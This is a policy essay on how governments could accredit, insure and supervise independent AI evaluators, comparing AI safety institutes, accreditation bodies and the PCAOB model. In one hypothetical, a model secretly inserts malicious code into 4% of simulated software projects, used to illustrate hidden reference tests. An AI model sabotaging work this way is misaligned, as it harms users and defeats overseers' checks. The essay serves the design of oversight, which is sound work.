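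Britain's government has been more hesitant about approving evaluators. The science department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, considered three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The department preferred to start with individuals because the standards for judging processes and firms were still immature. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills an assurance professional needs.

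The reasoning is sound, since an accreditation body can't check a firm against a standard that doesn't exist. But certifying people instead solves only part of the problem, because an examiner also needs to know what good work looks like. The code of ethics could be useful sooner, because rules about shares, job offers and confidential information don't depend on advances in testing. The roadmap covers AI assurance in general, so certification under it wouldn't show that someone could test a frontier model.

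Singapore has concentrated on giving testers practice. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI. This is a good way to find out what testers struggle with on real products, but the pilot did not license or accredit the firms that took part. Dubai comes closer to supervision by accrediting certification bodies.

### Immunity for evaluators

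Suppose an IVO reports that a model's biological safeguards are adequate, but its scoring software had marked dangerous answers as safe and nobody had checked the software. Someone then uses the model to make a weapon. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the victims probably couldn't sue the IVO, because its mistake was careless rather than wilful, but they could still sue the developer.

As with testing accidents, one large claim could ruin a small evaluator. Fathom adds that open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field and that insurers have little basis for pricing the risk. It also insists that legal protection shouldn't excuse shoddy work.

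The draft's immunity is too broad to meet that condition. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and insurance would lose everything whether the claim was for $10 million or $1 billion, so protecting it from the larger claim would hardly affect how careful it was. Protecting it from a $2 million claim would reduce its care much more, because it could pay that claim and would want to avoid it. Limiting damages to an insurable amount would therefore remove most of the fear of liability while keeping most of the incentive to be careful, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless evaluators more. Such a limit would also suit testing accidents.

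The threat of losing its licence could replace some of the pressure that lawsuits would otherwise put on an IVO, but the draft doesn't clearly make a careless mistake grounds for revocation. An IVO might therefore make a serious error without being sued or losing its licence.

The immunity might also cover accidents during testing. The sponsors' summary refers to claims for losses caused by a model that the IVO has audited, which could include losses from the model attacking an outside company during the audit. Congress should exclude such accidents from any immunity, so that evaluators keep a strong reason to isolate their tests from outside systems.

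### Audits as evidence in court

California and Connecticut offer legal benefits to companies that use evaluators. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the California bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care if the model injured someone, unless the victim proved otherwise. Many victims would have struggled to do that because they rarely have a developer's internal records. Companies would also have had a strong reason to seek the easiest certificate.

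The final law is much weaker. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered the audit anyway, so this rule is unlikely to make a developer less careful.

Connecticut's rule is narrower. A company can use its verification only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, and only for the risks the state approved that IVO to assess. The act also excludes companies that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a repair it required. That last exclusion might make companies more careful, because they could lose the benefit they had paid for if they ignored the IVO.

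Companies in Connecticut may still choose the IVO with the lowest targets, since a jury may not know how much the five IVOs differ. The department could reduce this risk by publishing each IVO's targets side by side and refusing to approve any targets far below the others.

Audit evidence can also help victims in court. If an audit listed a weakness and the developer didn't fix it, the report could be very damaging to the developer. This gives developers a good reason to fix what auditors find. But in California, where audits by IVOs are voluntary, it also gives a developer that expects bad results a reason not to order an audit.

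## Should national institutes supervise outside evaluators?

Neither AISI nor CAISI supervises outside evaluators today, although the Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI license them. The case for letting a national institute recognise evaluators and check their work has four premises:

1. Judging an evaluator takes hands-on skill in testing models, because good paperwork can hide a bad test.
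2. Institutes have much of the skill that exists outside the developers.
3. Institutes can check evaluators against secret reference tests.
4. Institutes don't depend on developers' fees.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an assessor who has never tried to get a model to show a hidden ability may not notice that a team gave up too early. The second premise is truer of Britain and the United States than of most countries. Groups like METR and Apollo Research also have the skill, but as supervisors they would be judging themselves or their competitors.

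Suppose AISI has found that a model adds malicious code to 4% of simulated software projects, and hasn't published the result. As a reference test, it could give an evaluator the same model and see whether the evaluator notices the behaviour. An evaluator that ran 100 similar projects would see it at least once about 98% of the time, but one that ran only 25 would miss it about 36% of the time. The test would therefore show whether the evaluator knew how much testing was enough. Few other organisations have both unpublished results and access to the models that produced them.

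Evaluators may try harder if they know they are taking a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar and colleagues, suggests hiding proficiency tests among an evaluator's ordinary jobs where possible. For AI, a developer would usually have to cooperate, because the evaluator would need to believe the test was a real job.

### Institutes would be judging their competitors

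Institutes and outside evaluators compete for early access to models, for staff and for the credit when they find something dangerous. If an evaluator invents a method that makes an institute's past results look poor, the institute has a reason to call the method unsound. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a supervising body shouldn't conduct evaluations at all. They divide the work according to four principles:

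- **Findings are evidence.** Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about them.
- **Rule-makers don't apply the rules.** Legislators decide which systems need an evaluation and standards bodies write the requirements, but neither does any testing.
- **Evaluators don't police themselves.** A separate body designates them and reviews their work.
- **Payers don't control evaluations.** Companies contribute to a pooled fund, and someone else assigns the evaluators.

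An institute that wrote the standards, tested models and licensed other testers would break the second and third principles. The second seems too strict for voluntary guidance, because running tests probably improves AISI's advice on testing. The third is more important, because an institute with a mistaken method could impose it on every evaluator in the country, leaving nobody to point out the mistake.

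An institute could put the staff who supervise outside evaluators in a separate unit with its own manager, bar them from working on the institute's own tests, and let rejected evaluators appeal to people outside the institute. This would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a tester rejecting a group that had just contradicted their results. But supervisors and testers would still share a director and a budget, and in a small institute they would probably be friends.

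Other fields let competitors judge each other, within limits. Kalkar and colleagues point to ABET, an American non-profit that accredits engineering and computing degrees. It relies on expert peer review, publishes its criteria and has a formal appeals procedure. A professor may help assess a rival university's course, but the professor's own university doesn't decide whether the course keeps its accreditation. An institute could similarly advise on an evaluator's work while another body made the decision.

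### Limited staff and dependence on developers

Every institute employee who inspects an evaluator has less time to test models. Thurnherr and colleagues also worry that institutes could become a "single point of failure" if governments cut their funding, and recommend developing a group of outside evaluators with varied funding sources. If an institute supervised all these evaluators, a budget cut could weaken both its own testing and its checks on theirs.

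Supervision may require only a small staff, though. Suppose ten evaluators each complete eight assessments a year, and the supervising body inspects a quarter of them. If each inspection takes two people one month, the 20 inspections would occupy between three and four full-time staff. Even if handling applications and appeals took several times as many people, the total would be far below the hundreds who might be needed to test ten models a year at the high end of Stein and colleagues' estimates. Hiring the inspectors would be harder than funding them, because as a group they would need to understand viruses, hacking and deception.

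The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that would work for the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with industry for staff more easily than a normal government office can.

Institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, even though they don't need their fees. If AISI withdrew recognition from an evaluator that OpenAI liked working with, OpenAI could become slower to share its next model with AISI. This pressure would be lower if the supervisor worked mostly from the evaluator's records, as it often can, but it would still need the model to re-run a test. A legal right to that access would solve the problem better than any promise from a developer.

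### Political control

The secrecy that makes reference tests useful also makes them easy to abuse. A government that disliked an evaluator could have its institute announce that the evaluator had failed, and no outsider could check the questions or the scoring. CAISI's reported pause on publishing and the White House's request to keep new models from AISI show that politics can quickly affect institutes' work.

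An institute could let a few cleared outsiders see the test and the evaluator's answers, and it could give written reasons for every refusal. These measures would make abuse harder, but they wouldn't protect the institute's leadership or budget.

The four premises are mostly true, but they show only that supervision would be worse without an institute's expertise and access, not that the institute should have the final say. Someone else could make the decision using the institute's advice and reference tests, as a court uses an expert witness.

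### How American financial auditors are inspected

Kalkar and colleagues' main model for checking evaluators' work is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. *Financial Assurance*, from NTIA, another part of the Commerce Department, had already listed a similar board for AI among the suggestions that emerged from public comments on AI accountability.

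The PCAOB inspects accounting firms with more than 100 public companies as clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Its description of the 2026 procedures sets out these steps:

1. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, partly at random and partly by risk. The firm can't influence the choice.
2. They read the auditors' working papers and interview the team.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then send a written comment, to which the firm can reply.
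4. The board publishes a report. The most serious findings, in Part I.A, are audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.
5. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

A Part I.A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's records and the company's public filings, but have no direct access to the company's books. An AI supervisor with the same limits could tell that an evaluator had drawn too strong a conclusion, but not whether the developer had withheld a damaging record. It would do better if it could also re-run some of the tests on the model.

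The 12 months of secrecy would also be too long for AI. The secrecy gives firms a good reason to fix their problems, but a leading developer might release six models in that time, and its customers would be relying on an evaluator whose weaknesses only the supervisor knew about.

### What the inspections have achieved

The inspections seem to have made investors trust company accounts more. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditors and when their financial years ended. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these differences in timing and found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the oversight applied to it. This is good evidence that investors became more confident, although it doesn't directly measure whether the audits became more accurate.

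The board's own results are harder to interpret. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
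| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates show that large, established audit firms can do a lot of poor work despite strict professional rules, though the rates don't measure how often audits fail overall because inspectors pick many audits for their risk. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators would do better than these firms without inspections.

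The fall in 2025 could mean that the auditors improved or that the regulator became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a one in 14,000 probability that the four largest firms' improvement that year was due to chance. If the earlier trend had continued, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, about double the actual figure. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

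The post's author suspects that the largest firms persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove some findings, but admits that this is speculation. There is also evidence of real improvement. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reports that the PCAOB's acting chair expected lower rates in 2025 before the new members arrived, though he couldn't say how much lower. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors also kept finding many faults elsewhere, including in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

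Enforcement fell more abruptly. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related enforcement actions in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Staff finishing cases before the chair left may explain some of the difference.

Outsiders can't tell which explanation for the better results is right, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. This secrecy is a serious weakness in a supervisor meant to make other people's work trustworthy. An AI supervisor should at least publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report, and who asked for the changes.

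### Five ways to organise supervision

Nobody has yet tried most of these designs on AI evaluators, so the ratings are rough.

| Design | Expertise | Independence from industry | Independence from government | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute accredits evaluators | Strong on AI, weak on accreditation | No fees, but needs developers' goodwill | Low | Low, but takes staff from testing | Fast |
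| An accreditation body decides, with the institute as adviser | Strong on both, if they work well together | Fairly high, though evaluators pay fees | Medium to high | Low | Fairly fast |
| A separate board like the PCAOB | Has to be hired | High, if companies must pay | Medium | High | Slow; needs a new law |
| The opt-in clearinghouse | Has to be hired | Medium; developers can leave | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
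| Evaluators regulate themselves | Strong on AI | Varies; many have close ties to developers | High | Low | Already under way |

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest **accreditation by an institute** as one option for public bodies. An evaluator could qualify by passing a review of its internal governance and proving that it follows certain standards. Other evaluators could still work without accreditation, so a slow or mistaken institute wouldn't shut anyone out. But an institute is least needed for reviewing governance, since ordinary accreditation bodies already do this for laboratories.

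An existing accreditation body could accredit evaluators, while the institute supplied the reference tests and helped judge the technical work. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service could make the final decision with advice from AISI. The United States has several accreditation bodies that compete for customers, so the government would need to set common requirements to stop evaluators from choosing the easiest one.

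Some companies would welcome this design. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House's accord with AI developers and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

**A separate board** could hire its own experts and wouldn't compete with the evaluators. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Kalkar and colleagues add that a body outside government could avoid official salary limits. But the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board even though the PCAOB is formally a private non-profit. The PCAOB is also expensive. Accounting Today gives its net operating revenue as $376.1 million in one recent year, when it inspected over 200 firms and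 more than 880 audits. An AI board would be much smaller, but it would need many of the same functions to oversee only a handful of evaluators.

The clearinghouse could see an evaluator's record before giving it more work. But it would both accredit evaluators and assign their jobs, so an evaluator that fell out with it could lose its accreditation and its work. The Supreme Court decisions that the Federation of American Scientists proposal cites in favour of private auditors also count against giving a federal clearinghouse so much control over them.

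**Self-regulation by evaluators** has already produced the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The forum's members understand the work and could update the rules in weeks. But they would be judging friends and competitors, and an evaluator that broke the rules could leave the forum.

Another option is self-regulation by developers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet models with input from industry. The body would be based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued that the new body's effectiveness would depend on design choices being made at the time. If such a body tested models itself, someone would need to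 check its work too.

The second design is the best choice while recognition is voluntary. It uses the institute's skills without letting it decide whether its competitors are recognised, and it doesn't need a large new organisation. If the law made developers hire recognised evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest ones, losing recognition could put an evaluator out of business. A separate board would then be worth its cost, provided its members had fixed terms and its funding didn't depend on a yearly political decision.

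### Institutes as brokers

Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that institutes could arrange outside evaluators' access to models. Suppose a small university team wants to test a biology model with its safeguards off. The developer might ignore the team's emails, but it would probably answer AISI, which could negotiate terms on the team's behalf. The team wouldn't need a paid contract with the developer to get access. AISI would see the terms developers were offering and could notice if nobody was testing an important risk.

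An institute can ask a developer for only so many favors, though. If a developer offered AISI an extra week with a new model in return for dropping the university team's request, AISI might accept. The arrangement would also make the evaluators' access depend on the institute's. If AISI had been the broker for every British evaluator in September 2026, the White House's request could have cut off all of them instead of only AISI.

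Evaluators should therefore be free to make their own agreements as well. An institute could publish standard terms and keep a public list of the requests that developers refused. It shouldn't both arrange access and decide who gets recognition, because an evaluator would then have two reasons to avoid annoying it. This is another advantage of the second design, in which the institute could arrange access while the accreditation body decided who gets recognition.

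### When an evaluator disagrees with the institute or the government

Suppose an institute reports that a model can't break into a simulated company network, and an outside evaluator then gets the model to succeed in four of ten attempts. If the institute also supervised evaluators, it would be judging the work that exposed its own mistake. An accreditation body that relied on the institute's advice would have the same problem, so it should ask another country's institute or a university. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes like this to a panel of other designated evaluators that had no part in the original work. They borrow the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.

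When an outside evaluator and the institute get different results, the reviewers should look at how each ran the test. If supervisors treated disagreement with the institute as a sign of incompetence, evaluators would learn to repeat its results, and there would be little point in having outside evaluators.

**An evaluator that also works for the institute** creates a conflict in the other direction. The institute knows the contractor's work better than anyone, which makes it a useful witness. But if the contractor lost its recognition, people might doubt the tests the institute had bought from it. Barring all contractors would exclude too many good evaluators. Instead, the staff who manage the contract could give evidence, and someone with no connection to it could advise on the decision. Financial audit has a similar problem, because some of the PCAOB's staff used to work for the firms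 it inspects. The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether those staff stayed out of inspections of their former employers.

An evaluator might also criticise the government, for example by reporting that its secret threshold for hacking ability is too high and lets dangerous models through. An institute that licensed evaluators would then be under pressure to find fault with that evaluator's work, and it probably could if it looked closely enough. Even if the institute behaved perfectly, other evaluators might keep quiet to protect their licences, and no one would know what they had left out.

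Self-regulation is the safest design in this case, followed by an accreditation body outside government. Any supervisor could reduce the danger by removing evaluators only for faults in their work, independence or security, and by letting them appeal to a court. It should also schedule inspections by a published rule, so that a critical evaluator could show if it was inspected out of turn.

### Foreign evaluators

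A British non-profit might want recognition in the United States so that it can assess OpenAI. An American institute could have good security reasons to refuse, but it might also refuse because it wants to protect American evaluators or resents foreign criticism of American companies.

The PCAOB has dealt with a similar problem for years. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019), more than 800 foreign firms had registered with the board. They face the same inspections as American firms, under agreements with many other countries, and the board's website lists the countries where it can't inspect. Cornerstone Research notes that the board could not inspect audits by firms based in China until 2022. The board also enforces its rules against foreign firms, which were the targets of nearly half of its enforcement actions over audits from 2022 to 2025.

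A supervisor could recognise a foreign AI evaluator if the supervisor's inspectors could visit it, read its records and re-run its tests. Accreditation bodies could build on existing international agreements, under which many already accept each other's decisions. The supervisor could also limit recognition to work that doesn't raise security concerns. A Chinese university, for example, might qualify to run black-box tests on public models without getting access to unreleased ones or to classified information about weapons. If China didn't allow inspections, the supervisor could still read the university's published results and try to repeat them, but it shouldn't formally recognise the university.
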